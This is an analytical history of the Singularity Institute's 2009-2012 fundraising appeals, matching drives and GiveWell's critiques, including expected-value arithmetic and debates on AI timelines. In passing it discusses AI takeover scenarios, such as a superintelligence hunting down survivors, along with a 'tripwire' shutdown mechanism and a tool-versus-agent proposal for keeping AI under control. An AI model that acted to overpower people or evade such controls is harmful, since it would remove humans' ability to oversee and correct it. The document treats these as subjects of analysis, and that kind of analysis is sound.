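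Karnofsky objected that people who reason this way treat a wild guess like a careful measurement. He compared a restaurant whose 200 reviews average 4.75 stars with one whose three reviews average five. Most people would trust the 4.75 rating more, because they know that few restaurants deserve a perfect score and three reviews are weak evidence that this one does.

The calculation begins with a prior, which is what a person believes before seeing the estimate, usually from experience of similar cases. The person then moves from the prior towards the estimate, and moves further if the estimate is more reliable. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow bell curves, the result is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by the square of its standard deviation, a measure of spread.

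Suppose the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has an error as large as X. The adjusted value is then X/(1 + X²), which is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100. Beyond a certain point, a larger estimate should impress a donor less, provided that its error grows with it.

Charities differ so widely that it helps to count in factors of 10 when applying this to Salamon's number. Suppose a donor's prior for a good charity is one life per $1,000, give or take a factor of 10, and that Salamon's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The donor's best guess should then be about one life per $170, which is better than the prior but about 1,300 times worse than Salamon's figure.

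The best reply is that the donor's prior could reasonably be wider, because a few past projects have done far more good per dollar than the rest. If the prior allows a factor of 100 either way, the best guess improves to about one life per $11. The campaign to eradicate smallpox, for example, cost about $300 million and ended a disease that had been killing roughly two million people a year. A narrow bell curve makes such cases almost impossible, but a distribution with fatter tails allows for them and shrinks an extreme estimate much less. One of the sceptic's opponents had said something similar on Less Wrong. He thought small efforts could quite possibly have disproportionate effects, so he did not start by assuming that a figure like Salamon's was very unlikely.

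The reply is stronger still when the prior is about the chance of success. Hardly anyone disputes that extinction would kill everyone alive, so the doubtful part of the estimate is how much a small group can change the probability of extinction. $500,000 needs only about a one in 14 million chance of averting extinction to do as much good as it would at a charity that saves a life per $1,000. Karnofsky's argument shows that a donor should not believe in a chance of one in 1,700 just because someone has calculated it, but this does not by itself mean that the true chance is below one in 14 million.

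But at that level donors also have to consider whether the gift might do harm, which Salamon's estimate left out. Her four probabilities can make the benefit of current work small, but never negative. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, written by a listener, gives an example of possible harm. It puts a 20% chance on AI coming from a clean theory of intelligence, the kind the Institute was studying, and a 60% chance on AI being messy and developing slowly by trial and error. If the Institute discouraged work on messy AI, it might leave people less prepared for the more likely case, and a gift to it could lead to more deaths.

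One commenter saw no reason both kinds of research could not continue side by side. Another suggested that the Institute worked on clean AI because most academics were already working on messy AI, so an extra researcher would contribute more to the clean kind. The listener answered that very few people were trying to make messy AI safe. He wanted to learn more first about which kind was more likely, in keeping with Salamon's advice to recalculate more carefully if the stakes might be high.

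## The matching challenges of 2009 to 2011

Two months after Salamon's talk, the Institute's staff opened the first of four fundraising drives, the last of which closed in February 2012. In none of them did the staff name a year for the arrival of AI. The nearest thing to a date came from a donor, Jaan Tallinn, who expected machines to take over "this century". The staff gave donors other reasons to act soon:

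| Drive | Matching money | Raised from donors | What took the place of a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 to February 2010 | $100,000 from five sponsors | $100,000 | Research papers with prices |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | $125,000 from two sponsors | $125,000 | A single chance, and few people preparing for it |
| July to August 2011 | $125,000 from 19 sponsors | $125,000 | Leverage, and visible progress in AI |
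| December 2011 to February 2012 | None advertised | $143,049 | A ten-year head start on a subject now in the news |

### Research papers with prices

Edwin Evans and four other supporters put up the money for the first drive, the Singularity Research Challenge. In the terms that Khan copied, the staff said they had put more details of their work online than ever before, so that donors could "easily fund the proposals" they supported most.

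*SIAI Matching Challenge*, a blog post from Christmas Day 2009, reproduces the budget for one proposed paper on anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist as observers. The staff allowed 1.25 months of work for an ordinary conference paper and 50% more for this one because it drew on many subjects. At $2,400 a month, the work came to $4,560, and travel and conference fees brought the total to $5,960. The full $200,000 would have paid for about 33 such papers. No earlier appeal had specified so exactly what donations would buy, although donors still had to judge how much a paper on anthropics would reduce the danger from AI.

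Anyone who gave at least $1,000 could also suggest a new topic to Salamon. The blogger, whose main concern was suffering, was already paying the Institute for papers related to how AI might affect wild animals.

Few donors chose a specific project to fund. When the drive reached its goal, $78,455 of the $100,000 was in the general fund. One reader complained that the web page discouraged small gifts by showing projects with $5 towards a cost of thousands. A donor in India considered paying for a paper on how many lives a dollar could save, then decided that the staff could better judge where to put his $500. Someone involved in the research later wrote that donors had specifically funded only two papers.

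The only deadline in the appeal was the end of the match. Michael Anissimov, who wrote for the Institute's blog, called the last Sunday the "final chance to donate for maximum impact".

### Friendly AI in 1890

That same month, a Less Wrong reader questioned whether the work was urgent. He agreed that somebody must do it someday, but he did not expect to see general AI in his lifetime. He asked whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues would still call Friendly AI the most important thing they could do if they found themselves in 1890, 81 years before the first microprocessor. He would have told them to "discover" that DDT, first synthesised in 1874, kills insects, and to use it against mosquitoes.

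Another reader answered that Friendly AI would still be the top priority in 1890. The reader said that it would be best to finish the mathematics before anyone built a vacuum tube, and that nothing else was worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction. Someone then changed the time traveller's destination to ancient Greece, where nobody would have understood the mathematics. The reply was that he should spend his life making sure it survived, if necessary by carving it into the walls of obscure caves. Another reader remarked that people still care what Greek mathematicians had to say.

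The first reader replied that later generations would be better at solving such problems, just as people now are better able than their ancestors to deal with epidemics and global warming. He made an exception for a collapse that returned civilisation to its state before 1920. He did not object to slow research as such, since he had given a little money to work on ageing that he thought would take at least 30 years to produce results.

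The case for starting in 1890 assumes that people at the time could make real progress, that their results would survive, and that without their work the theory would come too late. The first assumption is doubtful, because mathematicians had no precise definition of computation until the 1930s. The third matters because, if AI arrives in 2050, a theory finished in 1950 is worth no more than one finished in 2000, as long as both are sound and people use them. DDT, by contrast, would have begun saving lives at once. Chemists discovered its effect on insects in 1939, so the time traveller would have gained almost 50 years of protection from malaria.

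Even if AI is far off, leaving the problem to later generations also makes sense only if they have enough time between getting better tools and the arrival of AI, and use that time to work on the problem. The reader was 27 and might have lived until about 2060. If AI arrives in 2065 and the theory takes 50 years, work has to begin by 2015, even though he would never see the result. His objection therefore depends on both how long the theory takes and when AI arrives, but he estimated only the arrival date.

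His comparison with epidemics has another weakness. People learned to control diseases by watching them spread and trying remedies, many of which failed. That method is not available if the first failure leaves no chance to try again.

He was probably right about 1890, but the example is a weaker objection to the Institute than he thought. Researchers in 2010 had computers, a theory of computation and a mathematical theory of decisions, so they could at least begin the work. Another reader thought the example was meant only to show that "AI could destroy the world at some point" is not a sufficient reason to work on it at every point in history. That seems correct, and it meant the Institute needed to say something about timing, even if it could not give a year.

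### Doubts about evidence and image

In August 2010 a German reader raised a broader objection in the Less Wrong post *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* The reader compared the case for the Institute to a castle in the air, because its estimates supported one another without resting on data. No third party had examined them and there was no peer review, the reader wrote, "yet people are willing to donate considerable amounts of money". The reader also wondered why people who knew the subject, such as Vinge, Hanson, Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, were not using all their influence to warn others.

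Yudkowsky replied that suspending judgement was "not a realistic policy". He said donors should multiply the value of the work by the probability that the claims were true, and give to whatever did the most good per extra dollar. For evidence, he pointed to his debate with Hanson over how quickly an AI could improve itself. He denied that the argument relied on exponential trends, which he called "Kurzweil's thing". On peer review, he said scientists had little reason to read very long arguments because they would gain no prestige by doing so.

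If he was right about the incentives, scientists' silence was weak evidence against the Institute, but it also made neglect harder to use as a reason for giving. A donor who learns that hardly anyone works on a problem cannot tell from that alone whether others have overlooked it or have examined it and found no real problem. An independent review would have helped donors tell which was true, and the Research Challenge papers were partly an attempt to get one. A regular donor wrote in the same discussion that he hoped the papers would bring review "in other respected venues".

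This donor had paid more than 3% of the Institute's operating costs that year, on what he called an upper-middle-class income. He thought people might destroy themselves within 100 years, by nuclear, biological or other means, and that "we don't have much time", although he admitted that the best predictions were not very good. He expected the Institute to fail, but supported it because he thought the danger was neglected and he had eliminated the alternatives. He said he would switch if someone showed him a better one.

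Yudkowsky also said that he was writing a book on rationality, after which he would study mathematics for a year and then return to Friendly AI research, "hopefully forever". The year of study could have been the best preparation for a hard theoretical problem, and the book might bring in other researchers. But a donor who gave because they believed time was short would have wanted to know that the Institute's best-known researcher expected to be away from the main problem for more than a year.

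The Institute also had an image problem. When a reader asked in February why GiveWell had not evaluated the Institute or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, someone answered, "They are weird." A supporter in the same thread wanted a peer-reviewed paper to show his practical-minded friends, who knew him as a science fiction fan and gave him "all sorts of looks" when he presented the argument himself. In October Ben Goertzel, the Institute's director of research in 2007, published a blog post titled "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

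In late 2010, Peter Thiel asked wealthy guests in San Francisco to support eight organisations, including the Institute. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* reports that he offered to match gifts until New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. With about 200 guests, the Institute could have received at most about $200,000 in matching money. Thiel conceded that the groups' aims might sound "really weird and really strange" to lay people, and argued that anything truly new will look that way. Bad new ideas can look just as strange as good ones, so his argument gave guests no way to choose between them.

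### Tallinn's "only one shot"

Tallinn and Evans sponsored the second drive, which opened at about the same time. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* asked whether readers were interested in "optimal philanthropy", defined as getting the greatest expected future benefit to humanity from each charitable dollar. It described the intelligence explosion in a sentence and said that working towards a good outcome offered "an extraordinary chance to make a difference".

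Most of the urgency came from Tallinn. He said humans had come to dominate the planet through intelligence, and added, "This century we are going to cede that crown to machines." Because people had "only one shot at getting the transition right", he thought the importance of the Institute's work "cannot be overestimated". He had found no organisation on his side of the world that took the problem as seriously, so he was prepared to follow the Institute "across 10 time zones".

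"This century" left 90 years, so the claim could not help a donor decide whether to give in 2010 or 2015. Tallinn was still very confident in it, saying what "we are going to" do without adding "likely". In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that nobody should be 90% sure of AI by 2100. The staff were quoting a supporter rather than making their own forecast, but they chose to print a more confident claim than their researchers were willing to defend soon afterwards.

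His remark about a single chance supported the argument more than his date did. It is a reply to readers who wanted to leave Friendly AI to later generations, because people who get only one attempt cannot learn from a failed one. But the remark also needs support. If AI systems improve gradually, people may see several smaller failures first and correct them, as Brooks had suggested at the 2007 Summit. And even if there is only one attempt, the problem can be important without one charity's work on it being equally important.

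Tallinn's support improved the Institute's image more than it strengthened its evidence. A founder of Skype was harder to dismiss than an anonymous enthusiast, and he was risking his own money. Still, most of the early donations seem to have come from people who already knew the Institute. When the progress bar stood at $8,500, a donor added up the gifts mentioned on Less Wrong and got about $6,700, or nearly 80%. Readers there upvoted donors, and one joked that the Institute was selling votes.

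Not everyone there was persuaded. One donor thought there was a 90% chance that the Institute would fail and humanity would be extinct by 2100, and gave in the hope of lowering it. Another reader respected the staff but doubted that their approach would lead to a Friendly AI. He expected to know more later, so he planned to keep his money, earn interest and decide then. Waiting made sense only if the chance to help would last, and the appeal contained nothing to indicate whether it would.

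Donors gave the full $125,000 by the deadline. When MIRI announced the result, the staff wrote that the Institute depended "entirely on contributions from individual donors to exist".

### Leverage and Watson

The third drive opened on 22 July 2011. Its 19 sponsors included Evans again, the investor Luke Nosek, the company Quixey and "Clippy", a Less Wrong user who claimed to be a machine that wanted only to make paperclips. Regular readers knew the joke, which comes from a standard example of an AI with a harmless-sounding but disastrous goal. A stranger who saw the name in a charity's list of major donors might have reacted as Thiel feared.

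MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) cited recent events to show that the subject was current. It said that IBM's Watson had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions in February, making it "clear that the field is making steady progress". It also noted that a Slate journalist had called for serious discussion instead of jokes about robot apocalypses, and that the Singularity had been on the cover of TIME.

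Readers disputed the Watson example in *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, the Less Wrong discussion of the appeal. One saw little in Watson beyond machine learning methods that played the game in a very artificial way, much as chess programs play chess. Another considered it the flashiest achievement in any three-to-five-year period, but only in narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. A third concluded that AI had a long way to go because Watson had answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "US Cities" about a city with one airport named after a battle and another named after a war hero. A person can solve that clue by going through the large cities and the names of their airports.

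Others pointed out that one mistake proves little, since human contestants make them too, but the argument over the clue was about the right question. Watson was good evidence that AI was improving at particular tasks. The phrase "steady progress" suggests that smarter-than-human AI is getting closer, without committing anyone to a date. To support a claim about when it would arrive, the staff would also have had to show how such tasks lead to general intelligence and how much was still missing.

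The staff ended the appeal with a quotation from Thiel, who said that as an investor he always asked how much leverage his money would have and where a small amount could "make a big difference". He said the Institute had talented people working on the right problem "on a shoestring budget", which made it "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". In 2007 Emerson had described the leverage as temporary. Thiel set no time limit and attributed it to the Institute's small size, so it would last as long as the Institute stayed small and its work was good.

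As the Institute's largest donor, Thiel was hardly neutral, though he had backed his opinion with money. He also didn't say how much a small amount had changed so far. The staff had promised evidence on this before. In February 2010, supporters were waiting for an academic paper on the Institute as an optimal charity. The Tallinn-Evans appeal used the phrase "optimal charity" that December, and in July 2011 the Institute still listed "well-researched documents" making the case among its plans for the coming year.

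The list of achievements was more substantial, with seven research papers and help for David Chalmers with a paper on the Singularity, to which a philosophy journal was devoting a whole issue. This answered the complaint that no outsider had examined the argument. Other items were harder to check. The staff called a rationality training camp "wildly successful", and a reader who had seen only a few participants' own accounts asked, "If it actually were a failure, how would we know?"

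A commenter also accused the staff of creating "an artificial sense of urgency" with phrases such as "Donate now", and then donated anyway. Someone replied that these were ordinary fundraising techniques, which was true. But the complaint was partly fair, because the 31 August deadline had nothing to do with AI, and a reader who remembered the previous drive could expect another one soon.

Closing dates seemed to prompt donations. According to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011), the drive reached its goal near midnight on 29 August, two days early. In *2011 summer matching challenge success*, a donor recalled that the total had been under $30,000 only about two weeks before. If so, more than three-quarters of the money came in during those two weeks. Another possible cause of the surge was Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. A reader wondered whether the surge followed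 his announcement about when new chapters would appear, and a supporter later recalled that an earlier offer to publish chapters sooner had worked well.

### A head start on TIME magazine

MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) opened the year-end drive on 27 December 2011 with the claim that AI was "more relevant than ever". It cited two new academic books on the ethics of machines and robots, and US military-funded research on autonomous weapons. The staff wrote that these projects dealt with limited uses of AI and missed the main problem, how to make smarter-than-human AI benefit humanity. They said the Institute had worked on that problem "longer than anybody", starting ten years before TIME put the Singularity on its cover.

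This presented the world as "waking up" to the problem, which made the Institute look less eccentric. But the Institute was still needed because the attention was on the wrong part of the problem. The claim about a decade is defensible because the cover appeared in February 2011 and Friendly AI had been part of the Institute's programme by 2001, although the staff were then still trying to hasten the Singularity.

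TIME's cover on Kurzweil's ideas carried the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The staff mentioned the cover in two consecutive appeals but left out the year. They could use the attention Kurzweil's date attracted without taking responsibility for it.

One supporter criticised the plans for the money from a donor's point of view. The first item was the next Summit, but he said Summits usually broke even or made a small profit, so his extra dollar would not decide whether it took place. The second was a new website, which he thought was probably important but unexciting. He wanted the staff to explain why the Institute was the best use of a donor's money, and drafted some text for them.

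The drive began slowly. A post on Less Wrong reported that it was only 20% full, and a fairly regular donor wrote that he had not heard of it until then. The staff had set 20 January as the closing date, but MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012) reports that the drive ran until 20 February and raised $143,048.84 from 101 people, an average of about $1,400. The staff apparently extended the drive by a month to raise more money, which is common in fundraising but suggests that the closing date was not firm.

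### Does a match double a gift?

In the summer of 2011 the staff told donors that a matched gift would "double your impact". That is true only if each dollar given brings in a matching dollar that the Institute would not otherwise have received.

A Less Wrong reader doubted that the backers' money depended on other people matching it. He asked what 20 or so regular donors with money to spare for the Institute would do with it if nobody matched them. He expected them to give it at the end of the drive anyway, unless they had signed an agreement to "blow the money on a giant party".

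One of the sponsors, Guy Srinivasan, took up the idea. He had pledged $1,100, which his employer, Microsoft, would match. If the drive reached only 80% of its goal, he would give 80% of his pledge and spend the rest on a party he would not otherwise have held. He called the plan "totally non-binding". His pledge made up less than 1% of the sponsors' $125,000, and nobody else in the discussion made such a specific promise.

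In December 2011 GiveWell's *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving* set out three kinds of match:

- In an illusory match, the large donor would give the money in any case.
- In coordination matching, a project needs a fixed sum, and the large donor will pay part of it only if others supply the rest.
- In influence matching, the large donor really will keep the money unless others give, and makes this condition in order to affect where they give.

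GiveWell thought most matches were illusory. Some of its own donors were planning six-figure gifts and would probably have agreed to call them matching funds, but GiveWell refused to ask them because doing so would have felt dishonest.

Srinivasan mentioned his pledge in the comments and wondered whether it was "somewhat like extortion", since he was threatening to waste money unless strangers paid. Karnofsky agreed that it was. He argued that if enough donors refused to respond to such conditions, sponsors would have no reason to impose them and would give unconditionally. A reader of the Tallinn-Evans appeal had made the same complaint a year earlier and had received a good answer. Suppose that A and B would each rather keep a dollar than have the Institute get one, but would each give up a dollar for the Institute to get two. Neither gives without an agreement, but a match leads both to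 give, which they both prefer. Each gift then does bring in a second dollar, but the Institute still receives only $2 in total, so A and B cannot add their effects together and claim $4.

Real sponsors probably fall between these cases. A commenter on the summer drive suggested a model in which a sponsor's satisfaction from giving grows with the cube root of the money that reaches the Institute, while satisfaction from personal spending grows in proportion to the amount spent. The commenter calculated that if every dollar from the sponsor attracts another, the sponsor's gift should rise from $1 to about $1.41. The calculation compares total satisfaction when it should compare satisfaction from the next dollar, but correcting this leaves the ratio between the two gifts unchanged. In this model, the sponsor would have given $1 of every $1.41 in matching money anyway, so the match adds about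 29 cents, rather than a full dollar, to each dollar from an ordinary donor.

The cap on a drive reduces the effect further. If C is the cap, R is the amount that everyone else will give and g is one donor's gift, the gift releases matching money equal to min(R + g, C) − min(R, C). This is zero if the others would reach the cap anyway, even if the sponsors are sincere. All three matched drives reached their caps, the summer drive two days early. A donor who gave $500 in early August may only have replaced the last $500 that someone else would have given. The match was worth most to donors who had good reason to think the drive would fall short of its cap.

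If a donor sees a 30% chance that the drive will fall short by at least the size of the gift, and a 50% chance that the sponsors would then keep their money, the expected effect of a dollar is $1.15.

There is some evidence that the Institute's sponsors did keep unmatched money. Thiel seems to have paid only about $125,000 of the $200,000 he pledged in 2007, when the drive fell short. One Less Wrong donor suspected that Thiel had used that drive to measure popular support and had given less afterwards because of the result. If so, small gifts to a drive could affect how much a large donor gave long after it ended.

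Other evidence suggests that the drives partly collected money that would have come anyway. One supporter, who had donated just before the Tallinn-Evans drive began, made a New Year's resolution to check for upcoming matches before donating again. Gifts like his would move from one month to another without adding to the year's total. Donations to the Institute fell by about 12% in 2011, even though it completed two matched drives that year worth $500,000 on paper, but some of the money from those drives may belong to the 2010 accounts. The winter drive, which apparently had no match, raised more from ordinary donors than any of the matched drives, though it ran longer than two of them.

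*The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* recommends that donors take a match into account only when the sponsor will match gifts to any charity. Microsoft's scheme came close to this standard. Thiel's offer for eight organisations came closer than the Institute's own drives, none of which met it.

American tax law gave the Institute's large donors a better reason to wait for small ones. A commenter in the summer discussion quoted the staff's explanation of the public-support rule, under which any one donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support over four years. The staff also said the Institute was "running short on public support". If so, a small gift could allow a large donor to give more without endangering the Institute's status as a public charity, which is close to what GiveWell meant by coordination.

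The rule mattered more in some drives than in others. The Institute probably received between $2 million and $3 million over the four years to 2011, so the limit for one donor was roughly $40,000 to $60,000. If Tallinn and Evans split their match equally, each paid $62,500, slightly above the limit even without their other gifts. The 19 sponsors of the summer drive pledged an average of about $6,600, and most of their pledges would probably have counted in full as public support even without any small donors.

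## GiveWell's objections and the Institute's last appeals under its old name, 2010 to 2012

Several people had asked GiveWell what it thought of the Institute, and Holden Karnofsky first answered on its blog in June 2010. He wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors to do good. He knew about the issue only from two blogs and talking to Michael Vassar, so he planned to attend that year's Summit and said he might change his mind in either direction.

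Karnofsky explained his doubts in comments that August. He objected that most arguments for giving to reduce existential risk were "non-contingent", meaning they would sound equally good whatever was true about the present day, the project or its staff. Less Wrong readers had come across the same problem six months earlier, when they debated a hypothetical about Friendly AI in 1890. Karnofsky also preferred projects with some tangible result in the short or medium term, because the people running them find out sooner if they are wrong.

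### What more money would buy

In February 2011 Karnofsky put his questions to the Institute's staff, chiefly Jasen Murray, who ran its visiting fellows programme. They told him that the Institute spent about $500,000 a year, no more than it took in. Four salaries made up about $226,000 of that: $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, about $50,000 for the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, and $36,000 for Anna Salamon. The fellows programme cost another $15,000 a month.

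Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more work. The staff had no immediate plans for the extra money, but they mentioned three possible uses. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts, perhaps outside the Institute, to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition. The staff were also considering better living and working quarters, and they still hoped to fund a Friendly AI team eventually, after they had done the groundwork.

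Karnofsky concluded that the Institute was not yet asking GiveWell to send it new donors. He wondered instead whether existing donors should, in stock-market terms, "hold" or "sell". He wanted to see an achievement that many people had attempted and few had managed, and suggested harmless commercial products such as speech recognition. The staff replied that publishing generally useful AI research might help someone build an unfriendly AI first. Because they believed they were in a race, they did not produce some of the evidence that could have persuaded outsiders that they were able to build a friendly AI first.

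A few weeks earlier, the staff had told donors that they had "an extraordinary chance to make a difference". Both statements could be true. A problem may be urgent even if extra donations would go unspent, because the project lacks skilled people more than money. The staff wanted a small surplus so they could hire good people when they met them. But an appeal with a closing date suggests that money is worth more before that date than after it, and nothing the staff told Karnofsky supported that.

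The interview came up again during the December 2011 drive. A commenter on *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011) advised donors to read the interview and called the lack of plans "not a good sign". Muehlhauser answered that Murray's replies "did not well-represent" the Institute's positions and that the staff had since published a strategic plan. Louie Helm, the new director of development, compared the interview to asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America.

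Karnofsky replied that Vassar had arranged his meeting with Murray, and that Vassar and Willey had both corrected the notes before GiveWell published them. Helm said he had not known this. Murray may have been the wrong person to ask about money, but two senior people had seen his answer and left it unchanged.

Jaan Tallinn had also agreed with Murray, telling Karnofsky in a May 2011 phone call that the Institute seemed to have "enough funding for what they're doing now", although he wanted the staff to think about how more money could speed up the search for answers. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that representatives had since implied that the Institute did have room for more funding, but had shown no interest in explaining this to him in detail. The strategic plan did not settle the question, because GiveWell wanted to know which projects would go ahead only if donors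 gave more.

### Facebook before the Internet

The call with Tallinn was mainly about whether anyone could usefully work on AI safety so early. In the transcript, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) both edited, Tallinn says he would like the Institute to develop safety tools such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He admits there is "an unknown gap" between the present and the time when people might need such tools.

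Karnofsky said this was exactly his objection. To him it seemed "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn accepted the comparison but said he put the probability of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits, so he thought like someone with a terminal disease, who tries whatever might work. He thought doing nothing was much worse, even if it was not the ideal time to build the tools.

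The case for acting now depends on how much time is left, just as a patient with six months to live has more reason to try an unproven treatment than one who may have eighty years to wait for better medicine. Tallinn gave no such estimate. He gave only a double-digit probability "this century" for a "hard takeoff", a jump to superhuman AI too quick for people to react to. But he had a reason not to wait until the problem was obvious, since he still believed that people would get only one chance.

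Karnofsky expected people working with computers to surpass unaided people at every kind of thinking, including thinking about intelligence, before any machine did so on its own. He thought such a team could quickly redo everything the Institute had worked out and go much further. In a later email he argued that, for this reason, anyone developing knowledge for the very distant future was probably wasting their time.

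If he was right, the number of years until AI matters less than whether better research tools arrive first. Suppose there is a chance q that such tools come well before dangerous AI and that people use them to study safety. Research that the tools can replace is then worth only 1 − q times what it would otherwise be. When q is 90%, a donor who learns that AI will come in 20 years instead of 80 has no more reason to give unless the news also lowers q. It might, because a shorter wait leaves less time to invent and use the tools. Tallinn replied that the Institute's work might still matter, and that with such high stakes this was reason enough.

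Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call. Tallinn had compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei was not sure there was a bomb, and thought that the steps people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they probably would not apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs are little help to a bomb squad that may or may not be coming.

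The emails continued into June without either man persuading the other. According to *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011), Karnofsky thought they disagreed less about programming than about philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and about how people would probably use AI. A commenter who was helping the Institute wrote that if groups like it wanted charity evaluators to rate them, they had to become more transparent and make a clearer case for their work.

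### The critique of May 2012

By then GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs, which was open to any kind of charity, so it could no longer treat the Institute as outside its scope. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on Less Wrong why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the Institute. He let Muehlhauser read a draft first and promised to consider an official reply of up to 50,000 words. By September, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both responded at length.

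Timing was one of Karnofsky's lesser doubts. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* reproduces his list of these doubts, which begins with whether general AI was "imminent enough to be relevant" and whether other dangers were closer. He wrote that he would have found the Institute's case "strong" if these had been his only objections, so the missing date was not why he didn't recommend the Institute.

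Muehlhauser said that the question of when AI would arrive was too complicated for a blog post, and referred readers to his chapter with Salamon and to The Uncertain Future. But he claimed that AI was probably the first existential risk people would have to face, though he could share "only the tiniest fraction" of his evidence. The reason he gave was mostly about how deadly AI would be rather than how soon it would come. He argued that some people could survive a pandemic or a nuclear war in bunkers, whereas a superintelligent machine could hunt them down. In 2000 Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive before AI.

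Muehlhauser had better reasons for starting early, most of which did not require predicting when AI would arrive. The mathematics might take a long time. Companies had strong incentives to build AI but little incentive to consider global risks. The final change could be sudden even without an intelligence explosion, if programmers worked out the software long after the hardware was ready. They could then copy one AI onto billions of existing machines, a situation he called a "computing overhang".

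Karnofsky's three main objections were about whether the Institute's work would help at all:

| Karnofsky's objection | The Institute's reply |
|---|---|
| Even an AI built on a carefully checked theory of Friendliness would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster | Friendly AI is very hard, but disaster is almost certain if nobody tries |
| AI could be a "tool" that only gives advice, which is safer than an "agent" that acts | Tools have hidden dangers, and both kinds need the same experts |
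| There is a more than 90% chance that the idea of Friendliness will prove irrelevant or meaningless | The experts would study AI risk in general and change course as they learned more |

His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought that general AI could work like Google Maps, and that people could then use it to help with the theory of Friendliness, which would make earlier work on the theory pointless. He complained that the Institute had hardly discussed this possibility, and worried that the Institute was encouraging people to build agents.

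Yudkowsky replied that many experts had a solution to the problem that seemed obvious to them, and hardly any two had the same one. Kurzweil wanted people to merge with machines, for example, and the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI for several pages without mentioning tools. Yudkowsky said the Institute could not have answered every proposal in advance. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent. A reader who managed computer systems said he did something similar at work, letting a program act without asking him once it reliably gave him the right answers. Karnofsky had partly anticipated Muehlhauser's point. He said that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent would probably ignore any theory of Friendliness too, so the remedy was security rather than theory.

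The two figures of 90% weaken the Institute's case less than they seem to. If a theory that looks sound has a one-in-ten chance of working and a one-in-ten chance of being relevant, Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar falls by a factor of 100. Saving a life then costs $12.50, still far less than the $1,000 or so at VillageReach. Karnofsky said "over" 90%, so he may have had a larger reduction in mind. But his conclusion depended more on his distrust of such multiplication and on the possibility that the Institute was increasing the danger, which would make the benefit negative.

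Karnofsky was still not convinced after reading the replies, although he later changed his mind about the Institute. He pointed out that Muehlhauser had argued for the value of handling AI risk well, but not for how likely a donor was to help bring that about. Emerson had also left this out of his 2004 newsletter.

### A tiny chance of a vast benefit

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that the Institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak and its chance of success was tiny. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment that Yudkowsky had published. In it, a stranger threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people unless he is given a few dollars. Someone who decides by multiplying the number of deaths by the probability of the threat will hand over the money, because the stranger can always name a number large enough to make up for the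 low probability.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead had challenged this comparison on GiveWell's blog in August 2010. He noted that a voter in some American swing states has about one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody calls voting a mugging. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average, which he considered more valuable than a good election result. A one in 10 million chance of doing that equals a reduction in risk of one in a billion. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations might reduce the risk by that much.

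His argument shows that a small probability is not enough to make a gift foolish, but as he acknowledged, the gift could still be a poor one. If only people alive at the time count, cutting the risk by one in a billion saves seven lives on average, which GiveWell's best charities could do for about $7,000. A lifetime of donations would have to reduce the risk by much more than that to be worth choosing, unless the donor also counts people who would live in later centuries.

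Karnofsky replied that he did not object to low probabilities as such, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. He used "mugging" to mean a case in which he had no idea of the probability except that it seemed very low, which was how he felt about the Institute. He said that someone confident of a chance above 0.01% could reasonably come to a different conclusion. Salamon's estimate implied a chance of about 0.06% from one year of the Institute's spending, but Karnofsky was not confident in it.

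The Institute did not defend the argument either. In the 2011 interview, the staff told Karnofsky that others might invoke Pascal's Mugging on their behalf, "but we don't". Muehlhauser repeated this in 2012 and said the probability of a large impact was not tiny. Both sides therefore rejected the argument but disagreed about how likely a large impact was, which depended partly on whether the Institute's staff were good enough to affect the outcome.

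### Competence and the value of the next dollar

Karnofsky wrote that the Institute had few notable achievements and that its best-known supporters did not seem to share its views. He gathered from their talks at the Summits that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and that Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions, not from a theory of Friendliness. He suspected that they supported the Institute for the sake of the Summit or to promote ambitious technology. Muehlhauser admitted that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements, and said that as far as he knew it had never tried very hard to get them.

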